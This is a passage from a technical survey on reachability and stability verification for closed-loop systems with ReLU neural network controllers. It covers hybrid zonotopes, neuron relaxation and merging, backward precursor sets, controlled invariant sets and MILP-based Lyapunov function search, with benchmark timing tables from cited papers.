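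The description could be shorter, since a triangle needs only three generators and one equation. Each corner gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the equation makes the weights add up to 1. With this form for the 12 relaxed neurons, the cart's set would have size (60, 5, 41).

Zhang and Xu tested their method on a recurrent network with 10 hidden neurons that imitated a controlled double integrator. They compared five limits on the number of binary variables, and the sets shrank towards the exact one as the limit rose. For the two carts, they compared the exact sets with those for a limit of two binary variables. These tests show how much accuracy relaxation loses, but Zhang and Xu do not report running times for either system, so the time saved can't be judged from them.

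A relaxed precursor set is an over-approximation, so we can't use it to prove that a system reaches a goal. To prove that, we can fix the binary factors instead of relaxing them. Each non-empty piece we get this way is a constrained zonotope inside the exact set, and we can answer questions about it with linear programs. In the one-neuron loop x⁺ = x − 1.5·ReLU(x − 1), fixing the neuron to be on gives [2, 3], and every state in that interval reaches the target. But we lose every other piece, which here is [0, 0.5].

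### Merging neurons

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems With Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency*, also remove whole neurons. They first find the range of every neuron's output, then use a MILP to group neurons whose ranges fit inside a common narrow interval. They delete the grouped neurons and give the next layer an interval in place of their outputs.

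For example, suppose two neurons have outputs in [0.9, 1.1] and [1.0, 1.2], and a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Their combined contribution lies between 2 × 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.6 and 2 × 1.1 − 1.0 = 1.2. After the merge, that neuron instead receives an unknown number in this range. The reduced network can produce every output of the original, so a safety proof for the reduced network also holds for the original. But the unknown number no longer depends on the state, which makes the sets larger.

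The user sets the maximum width of the intervals. A second parameter relaxes neurons to triangles if their input range lies almost entirely on one side of zero. A value of 0.1, for instance, relaxes a neuron when one side of its range is at most a tenth as long as the other. Unlike the area rule, this rule ignores scale. It would relax a neuron with inputs from −1 to 20, whose triangle has area 10, but not one with inputs from −0.01 to 0.01, whose triangle has negligible area.

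They tried the method on the ground robot with a 100-neuron controller and computed forward sets for five steps. The tolerance is the largest allowed half-width of a group's interval, as a fraction of the widest output range in the layer.

| Tolerance | Neurons left at steps 1 to 5 | Time for five sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | Not reported | 47.36 s |
| 4 percent | 4, 3, 7, 13, 9 | 62.78 s |
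| 6 percent | 1, 5, 5, 10, 11 | 70.15 s |

With a tolerance of 4 percent, the five reduced networks have 36 neurons in total, compared with 500 in five copies of the original. But the calculation took longer, and a higher tolerance made it even slower. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' general claim that a larger tolerance reduces computation time.

A likely explanation is that the method spends most of its time computing the neurons' ranges. It finds each range exactly by solving two MILPs, so 100 neurons and five steps require 1,000 MILPs whether or not the neurons are later merged. Merging adds the grouping problem and enlarges the sets, which may leave more neurons unstable at the next step. The reduction should make later queries of the sets faster, but the 2024 letter reports no query times. Replacing the exact ranges with CROWN bounds, as the later work on recurrent networks does,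 would avoid most of the initial computation.

These timings also qualify the claim that hybrid zonotopes are fast to build. The cart's sets took only a few hundredths of a second to build because Zhang and colleagues simply chose bounds of −400 and 400. Finding tight bounds for every neuron can take much longer than all the matrix operations.

The same letter includes two-step backward sets for the 100-neuron controller. At the second step, the sets were more accurate than the boxes from BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP, even with a tolerance of 8 percent. Zhang and colleagues chose as the domain a region known to contain the precursor set, which should have kept the number of unstable neurons down. They do not give running times for this test.

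### Why a larger description can be easier to solve

Adding variables and equations can make a MILP easier if it tightens the convex relaxation. Suppose y lies between 0 and 1, δ is binary, and

y + δ = 1.5

If δ = 0, y must be 1.5, which is too large, so the only solution is δ = 1 and y = 0.5. To check whether y can be at least 0.8, a solver starts with the relaxation, where δ can be a fraction, and finds δ = 0.7 and y = 0.8. It then has to try δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately to show that it can't, so it solves three linear programs.

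The reformulation-linearization technique, which Glunt and colleagues apply to hybrid zonotopes, adds equations that exclude such fractional solutions. It multiplies the original equation by δ and by 1 − δ, then replaces the product δy with a new variable v. Since δ² = δ for a binary variable, the results are

v = 0.5δ

y − v = 1.5(1 − δ)

Multiplying the bounds 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 in the same way gives 0 ≤ v ≤ δ and 0 ≤ y − v ≤ 1 − δ. Combining the second equation with the last bound gives 1.5(1 − δ) ≤ 1 − δ, which holds only if δ = 1. So the relaxation now contains only the true solution, y = 0.5, and we can answer the question by solving a single linear program.

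This new description is sharp. With several binary variables, the technique must multiply by products of all of them, and the number of products doubles with each added variable. A set of size (n_g, n_b, n_c) becomes a sharp set with 2^n_b·(3n_g + 1) − n_b − 1 continuous generators and 2^n_b·(2n_g + n_c) equations. The number of binary generators does not change.

| Description of the network's set | Size | Relaxation |
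|---|---|---|
| As constructed | (83, 20, 71) | The entire domain |
| After removing redundant parts | (21, 5, 14) | Not sharp |
| With products of limited length | (1,118, 5, 504) | Area 3.2 percent larger than the convex hull |
| With all products | (2,042, 5, 1,792) | The convex hull |

Removing the redundant parts first was essential because the formula gives about 262 million continuous generators for the original set with 20 binary generators. Even the cart's precursor set one step back would need about 28 million. The technique is practical only for sets with few binary variables, although the version with limited products is smaller and gives nearly the same relaxation.

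Glunt and colleagues cite earlier optimisation studies in which sharp formulations reduced the number of branch-and-bound iterations. They do not report solution times for their own example, and the sharp version might not be faster there. With five binary variables, a solver has at most 32 cases to check, each a linear program with 21 variables. The sharp version replaces them with one linear program that has about a hundred times as many variables. A sharp description is more useful when we need the convex hull itself, for instance as a single convex obstacle for a path planner.

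Sharpness also has limited value in a safety check. With a sharp description, one linear program can prove safety if the starting set is convex and doesn't intersect the convex hull of the precursor set, but the solver still has to branch if the starting set lies in a gap between two pieces. In the one-neuron loop, for example, a single linear program can't prove that the starting set [1, 1.5] is safe, even with a sharp description.

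Glunt and colleagues prove that linear maps and Cartesian products keep a description sharp, and they cite a proof that Minkowski sums do too. They also give a new formula for unions, which adds one binary generator for each set in the union. These results don't help with the intersections in the precursor formula.

The size of a description is therefore only a rough measure of how hard it is to use, and it makes sense to tighten the pre-activation bounds before adding any variables.

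### Backward analysis with approximate sets

The alternative is to give up exact sets and store a box after each calculation. Every box takes the same amount of storage, and checking whether two boxes overlap is trivial. The hard part is then computing the box.

Akinwande and colleagues use this approach for nonlinear plants with ReLU controllers. They enclose the plant's equations in polyhedra, encode the network as a MILP, and find the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which the system could reach the target. These values define a box that contains the precursor set. They then repeat the calculation with this box as the domain, since the enclosures are tighter on a smaller domain. The procedure, called DRiPy, stops when a round shrinks the box's volume by less than 1 percent, or after ten rounds.

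The tests of DRiPy use three standard benchmarks: TORA (a cart with four state variables), a simple car (four) and an aircraft attitude model (six). Each benchmark has three controllers, one with the original number of neurons, one with half as many and one with twice as many. The table compares DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, an earlier method by Rober and colleagues, over five backward steps. Each range in the table covers the three controllers.

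| Benchmark | HyBReach-MILP: time, volume | DRiPy without refinement: time, volume | DRiPy with refinement: time, volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 1.1–1.4 s, 0.14 | 1.6–2.6 s, 0.16–0.17 | 5.2–6.7 s, 0.04 |
| Car | 4,740–5,501 s, 1,700–1,840 | 55–101 s, 151 | 125–1,898 s, 40–42 |
| Attitude | 1,872–2,257 s, 373,000 | 78–146 s, 25,700 | 627–1,166 s, 125 |

Refinement reduced the volume by a factor of about 4 on the first two benchmarks and about 200 on the third. HyBReach-MILP often reached the limit of 900 seconds per solver call on the two harder benchmarks. Its sets there are so large partly because Akinwande and colleagues had to use bounds from unfinished solver calls.

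Larger networks did not always take longer. With refinement, the attitude benchmark took 1,166 seconds for the smallest controller and 627 seconds for the largest. Computation time depends more on the plant and the number of refinement rounds than on the number of neurons, at least for these small controllers.

Refining the domain could also help exact methods. On a smaller domain, fewer neurons can switch, so we could first find a box around the precursor set and then build the hybrid zonotope only inside it. The 2024 experiment with the 100-neuron controller similarly used such a region, chosen in advance.

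Proving that a system reaches its goal was harder. To do this, Akinwande and colleagues need a box whose states all reach the target. Their best method samples points from the outer box, keeps those that reach the target, and fits a box inside the convex hull of those points. It then runs a forward analysis to prove that the whole box reaches the target. This took 9 to 14 seconds for TORA, 117 to 191 seconds for the car, and about 5,300 to 5,700 seconds for the attitude model. An earlier tool, BURNS, found larger sets for TORA but no usable set for the other two benchmarks.

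The complete strategy, FABRIC, computes forward sets from the starting set for most of the time horizon and backward sets from the unsafe region or the goal for the rest. To prove safety, it checks that the forward sets avoid the unsafe region and that the last forward set also misses all the backward sets. Akinwande and colleagues expect backward steps to take longer than forward steps, so they used only a few backward steps.

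| Benchmark | Forward and backward steps | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, avoiding the unsafe set | FABRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 and 5 | 2.0–3.3 s | 6.4–8.9 s | 10.1–16.7 s |
| Car | 47 and 3 | 1,158–2,928 s | 260–409 s | 261–385 s |
| Attitude | 8 and 2 | 5,823–7,223 s | 3,459–4,182 s | 7,350–10,659 s |

Three backward steps made the safety proof 4 to 7 times faster for the car, but for TORA the backward steps took longer than the whole forward analysis. The comparison slightly favours FABRIC, because one forward run can prove both properties, whereas FABRIC needs a separate run for each. Counting both runs, FABRIC was still 2 to 3 times faster than forward analysis for the car, but took up to twice as long for the attitude model.

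## Which other hybrid-system results carry over to ReLU networks, and under what conditions?

Any hybrid-system method that starts from an exact description of one time step can use the big-M encoding. The encoding is exact when the loop runs in discrete time on a bounded domain, the activation functions are piecewise linear, and the plant is linear or piecewise affine. If one of these conditions fails, we can usually still enclose the true step in a larger set, which is enough for a safety proof but not for every other result.

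### Why each condition matters

A continuous-time plant has no next state until someone chooses a sampling interval. If the plant is linear and its input stays constant between samples, the sampled model is exact, but only at the sampling instants. The system could pass through an unsafe region between them. Most nonlinear plants have no exact sampled formula. For example, Siefert and colleagues approximate a pendulum with a second-order Taylor polynomial and a time step of 0.1. To cover the omitted terms, they allow an error of up to 0.02 in the next angle and 0.26 in the next angular velocity.

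The bounded domain supplies the big-M constants. Hybrid zonotopes are also bounded, so they couldn't describe an unbounded precursor set anyway.

An activation function may have any finite number of straight pieces, but a curved one, such as the sigmoid, has only an approximate encoding.

Plants with curved dynamics cause the same problem. Suppose x₁⁺ = x₁² + x₂², and the target requires x₁⁺ ≤ 1. The precursor set is then a disc, which no finite union of polytopes can represent exactly. A piecewise-affine plant avoids this problem, except for the gap or ambiguity at any boundary where its update is discontinuous.

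### Nonlinear plants

The precursor identity doesn't require an MLD model. Its proof uses only the definition of the state-update set Φ, so we can build Φ any way we like.

If Φ contains every true transition and some false ones, the identity still finds every state in Pre(T), and perhaps some others. Siefert and colleagues prove this for forward sets, using the fact that linear maps and generalised intersections preserve containment. The precursor identity uses only these two operations, so the same argument applies to it.

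We can't get an under-approximation in the same way. It would need flat pieces that lie inside Φ, but the only flat pieces inside the graph of a function such as x⁺ = x² are single points. For curved plants, we can therefore use the identity to prove that the loop avoids an unsafe set, but not that it reaches a goal.

To build the larger set, Siefert and colleagues break the plant's equations into functions of one or two variables, a technique called functional decomposition. In their pendulum, x₁ is the angle and x₂ the angular velocity, and one of the two updates is

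x₂⁺ = x₂ + sin x₁ + 0.05·x₂·cos x₁ + 0.1u

The construction has three steps.

1. Name the nonlinear parts: w₄ = sin x₁, w₅ = cos x₁ and w₆ = w₅x₂. Everything else in the two updates is affine.
2. Approximate the graph of each part by flat pieces between sample points, widen the result by the largest possible error, and write it as a hybrid zonotope.
3. Join these sets with generalised intersections that match the variables they share. The affine parts need only linear maps, which add nothing to the size.

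The product w₅x₂ would normally require samples over a two-dimensional grid. Since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, two squares can replace the product, each sampled along a line. In the finest of four tests at similar accuracy, the grid gave a set of size (289, 122, 146) and the squares gave one of size (72, 34, 38).

A grid over all the state variables would grow exponentially with their number, but a suitable decomposition makes the growth polynomial. A theorem of Kolmogorov guarantees that any continuous function on a box can be written using sums and compositions of one-variable functions. The engineer still has to find a compact decomposition for each system, and there may not be an obvious one.

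### The pendulum and the collision-avoidance system

Siefert and colleagues gave the pendulum a controller with two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs and clipped its output to the torque limits. They joined the plant's set of triples (x, u, x⁺) to the controller's graph set.

| Set | Size after removing redundant parts |
|---|---|
| Plant | (113, 45, 63) |
| Controller | (76, 20, 56) |
| Closed loop | (184, 63, 117) |

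Matching two state variables and one input takes three equations, so the joined set starts at (189, 65, 122), and simplification removes little. Building all three sets took about 4 seconds, and simplifying them about 82. The controller's set is exact, so all the over-approximation comes from the plant.

They compared the method with four established tools on a similar pendulum, using a network with 50 hidden neurons, over one second in steps of 0.05 seconds. For a small set of starting states, all the tools succeeded. Three of them took less than a second, while the hybrid zonotopes took 312 seconds. For a larger set, only the hybrid zonotopes gave a usable result, after about 40 minutes. The other tools can also handle large sets if the user splits the sets up, and one of them, NNV, succeeded once the starting set was split into 160 parts.

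More than 96 percent of the hybrid zonotope method's time went into replacing its sets with simpler ones every three steps. Building the model and propagating the sets took only 8 seconds.

Their aircraft example is closer to a classical hybrid system. The Vertical Collision Avoidance System advises a pilot to climb, descend or hold course when another aircraft approaches. It has nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. The previous advisory determines which network runs, and that network's largest output determines the next advisory. The pilot may then choose among several accelerations. The plant is linear, and the rest consists of ReLUs and logic, so the set of transitions is represented exactly.

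Before building this set, Siefert and colleagues showed that only four of the nine advisories can occur in the region they studied if the aircraft starts with no active advisory, so they could leave out five networks. The closed-loop set has size (2,339, 842, 2,049) and took 2.8 seconds to build. Finding a violation of the safety requirement took another 0.8 seconds. Because the sets are exact, the violation is not a false alarm. The only other tool that applied reachability analysis to this benchmark split up the starting set and assumed a fixed rule for the pilot's choice.

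All of these results use forward sets. For their backward analysis of nonlinear plants, Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to enclose a curved function of one variable, both with N breakpoints:

| Method | How it encloses the function | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Special ordered sets | Line segments, widened everywhere by the largest error | (2N + 2, N − 1, N + 4) |
| OVERT | Separate piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds | (4N − 4, N − 1, 2N) |

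OVERT is usually tighter because its margin can shrink where the function is close to a breakpoint. It needs more continuous generators and equations than the other method, but no more binary variables. With five breakpoints, for instance, OVERT uses 16 continuous generators, 4 binary variables and 10 equations, while the other method uses 12, 4 and 9.

The enclosure error accumulates over several backward steps because each step uses the previous over-approximation as its target. Zhang and colleagues therefore include a refinement procedure to reduce this error.

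### Controlled invariant sets

A controlled invariant set can prove that a system will stay safe forever, which precursor sets over a fixed number of steps can't do. From each state in a controlled invariant set, some allowed input leads to a next state that is also in the set, so a set S is controlled invariant exactly when S ⊆ Pre(S). The condition uses Pre rather than the closed-loop set P because the input is free.

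The usual method for finding the largest such set in a safe region X starts with C₀ = X and repeats

C_{k+1} = C_k ∩ Pre(C_k)

Each round removes the states from which every input leads out of the current set. If a round removes nothing, then C_k ⊆ Pre(C_k), so C_k is controlled invariant. It is also the largest such set, because no round can remove a state that belongs to a controlled invariant set.

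This recursion carries over when a ReLU network models the plant. The network takes x and u and returns x⁺, so its graph set contains all triples (x, u, x⁺). Projecting out u gives Φ, and every round is then exact by the precursor identity. If X is also the domain of Φ, then Pre(C_k) lies inside C_k, so the intersection is unnecessary and the description grows by the same amount in each round.

However, the exact recursion may never stop. One example is x⁺ = 2x + u with u in [−1, 1] and X = [−4, 4], which a small ReLU network can represent exactly. The precursor set of [−a, a] is [−(a + 1)/2, (a + 1)/2], so the recursion gives intervals with half-widths 4, 2.5, 1.75, 1.375 and so on, which approach 1 without reaching it. None of these intervals is controlled invariant. For example, from 1.375 the best input still leads to 1.75, which is outside [−1.375, 1.375].

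Even when the recursion stops, detecting this requires testing whether one hybrid zonotope contains another, which takes a lot of computation. Guaranteeing invariance also requires an under-approximation of Pre(S), because an over-approximation could include states from which no input leads into S.

Boxes avoid these problems. A box lies in Pre(S) if a single input sends every state in the box into S. We can check this with an over-approximation of the box's next states, because if the larger set fits into S, the true one does too. A minimum box size also leaves only finitely many possible sets, so the recursion must stop. For x⁺ = 2x + u and boxes of side 0.4, the successive sets have half-widths 4, 2.4, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8, and the next round removes nothing. The final set, [−0.8, 0.8], is controlled invariant but smaller than the largest such set, [−1, 1].

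### Two algorithms for networks in the plant model

Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, use boxes for plants modelled entirely by a ReLU network. In each round, they use interval bounds and MILPs to prove which boxes have a way back into the current set, and keep only those. They guarantee that the recursion stops after finitely many rounds and returns a controlled invariant set. The box size is the only tuning parameter, and smaller boxes can give a larger invariant set but raise the maximum number of rounds.

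They also report that each optimisation problem scales linearly with the numbers of neurons, state variables and inputs, which can only refer to the problem's size, not its solving time. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 boxes along each axis, two state variables give 10,000 boxes, and four give 100 million. To save memory, Li and colleagues start with larger boxes and split them only where necessary.

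They then use the controlled invariant set in model predictive control. A controller that plans only a few steps ahead can drive the system into a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. Requiring the system to stay in the set prevents this, and the requirement is written as mixed-integer linear constraints. In a simulated lane-keeping task, the controller ran fast enough for real-time use.

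Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, criticise this method because it relies on MILPs, which makes it hard to apply to larger networks and restricts it to piecewise-linear activations. Their own method needs no optimisation solver and allows the plant model to be the sum of a known smooth function and a network that corrects it.

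For each box of states, the method bounds each coordinate of the next state between two affine functions of the input u. These bounds come from a Taylor expansion for the known function and from CROWN-type linear bounds for the network. The possible next states then lie in a box whose position and size depend on u.

This moving box can start or stop fitting into the current set only when one of its faces crosses the edge of a stored box. Each crossing corresponds to a hyperplane in the input space, which is a point if there is one input and a line if there are two. The hyperplanes divide the allowed input values into finitely many regions, and the answer is the same throughout each region, so the algorithm needs to test only one input value per region. If none works, it splits the box of states in half and tries again, until the pieces reach the minimum size.

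A second algorithm finds boxes from which every input leads out of the safe region or into a box already ruled out. States therefore fall into three groups: those certainly in the largest controlled invariant set, those certainly outside it, and those left undecided. Ye and colleagues prove that both classifications are correct and that the algorithms always stop. They do not guarantee a useful result at every resolution, and the first group may be empty.

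They tested the method on two systems with two state variables each.

| System | Network | Boxes per axis at the finest resolution | Time for the invariant set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, steering up to 5° | 8 and 4 ReLUs | 1,024 | 3.81 s |
| Lane keeping, steering up to 10° | 8 and 4 ReLUs | 1,024 | 0.86 s |
| Navigation in a turbulent flow | Three layers of 256 tanh neurons | 4,096 | 2,056 s |

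The flow example has 768 neurons with curved activations, which an exact mixed-integer encoding can't represent. Its computation time rose from 79.5 seconds with 1,024 boxes per axis to 245 seconds with 2,048, then by another factor of eight at the finest resolution. In both systems, finer boxes left fewer states undecided. The desktop computer had a graphics processor, which can test many boxes in parallel. Ye and colleagues do not time the earlier MILP method on the same problems, so the speed advantage is unmeasured.

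The guarantees apply to the learned model, which may differ from the real vehicle or flow. The networks had small average errors on validation data, but an average doesn't bound the largest error. Ye and colleagues leave invariance under this model uncertainty to future work.

### Stability through mixed-integer optimisation

The big-M encoding can also prove stability, and this doesn't require computing any reachable sets. Suppose the origin is an equilibrium, so f(0) = 0. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the origin, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step:

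V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x ≠ 0 in the region of interest

If such a function exists, the origin is asymptotically stable, meaning that runs that start close enough stay nearby and converge to it. The system is also certain to converge from every state in any set {x : V(x) ≤ c} that lies inside the region.

*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* describes how to search for a Lyapunov function V for piecewise-affine plants with ReLU controllers. The simplest candidates have the form V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is positive definite. Candidates of order 1 apply the same formula to the vector (x, f(x)), where f(x) is the next state, and candidates of order k include the next k states. Since f is piecewise affine, an order-1 candidate is piecewise quadratic, but the search doesn't have to list its pieces.

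For a fixed state x, the condition V(f(x)) < V(x) is a linear inequality in P. It has to hold for infinitely many states, so the algorithm starts with a finite sample and repeats three steps.

1. Choose a matrix P near the centre of the set of matrices that satisfy the condition at every sampled state.
2. Maximise V(f(x)) − V(x) over the region of interest, with the plant's switches and the network's ReLUs written as mixed-integer constraints.
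3. If the maximum is negative, stop, because V is a Lyapunov function. Otherwise, add the maximising state to the sample as a counterexample.

Each counterexample rules out the current P and all candidates on one side of it. Choosing P near the centre of the candidate set keeps the cut from being too small. If the matrices that work include a ball of radius r, the search finds one after at most on the order of ((k + 1)n)³/r² rounds, where n is the number of state variables. There is no such limit if no matrix works.

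For x⁺ = 0.8|x| and V(x) = x², the difference V(f(x)) − V(x) is −0.36x². Its maximum is 0, at the origin, so the optimisation has to exclude a small neighbourhood of the origin. With the constraint |x| ≥ 0.01, the maximum is −0.000036, which proves that V decreases outside that neighbourhood. Inside it, the loop is often linear, in which case the eigenvalues of its matrix determine whether it is stable.

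The optimisation in step 2 is harder than a MILP of the same size because its objective is quadratic and usually nonconvex, so the solver has to branch on real variables as well as binary ones. But the proof covers all future time with only k + 1 copies of the dynamics, whereas a multi-step precursor set needs one copy for every step.

The main example with a network is a pendulum that can hit an elastic wall, so its plant has two modes. The controller has two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs and imitates a predictive controller. An order-0 candidate proved stability on a region scaled to 86 percent of its full size, after 16 rounds and 13.7 seconds. An order-1 candidate covered the full region in 11 rounds and 90.9 seconds. One copy of the dynamics needs 40 binary variables for the neurons and two for the modes. Order 1 needs a second copy, which raises the total from 42 to 84.

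The choice of encoding also affects how long the search takes. Another example in the same paper has two state variables and a predictive controller without a network. Its closed loop needs 211 binary variables per step, one for each piece, when written as a piecewise-affine system, but only 64 when written with complementarity conditions. The search succeeded with order 2 in both cases, taking 4,380 seconds with the piecewise-affine encoding and 369 seconds with the complementarity encoding. An older method based on matrix inequalities took 39 seconds, but it failed on a system with four state variables, for which the new search took 681 seconds.

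As with precursor sets, a big-M constant that is too small can lead to a false proof, here by removing possible counterexamples. An enclosure of a curved plant or activation function is safe, since maximising over a larger set can only make the test stricter. But an enclosure with a fixed error can't show that V decreases close to the origin, where the true decrease becomes arbitrarily small. The method can then prove only that the system enters a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, not that it converges to the equilibrium.
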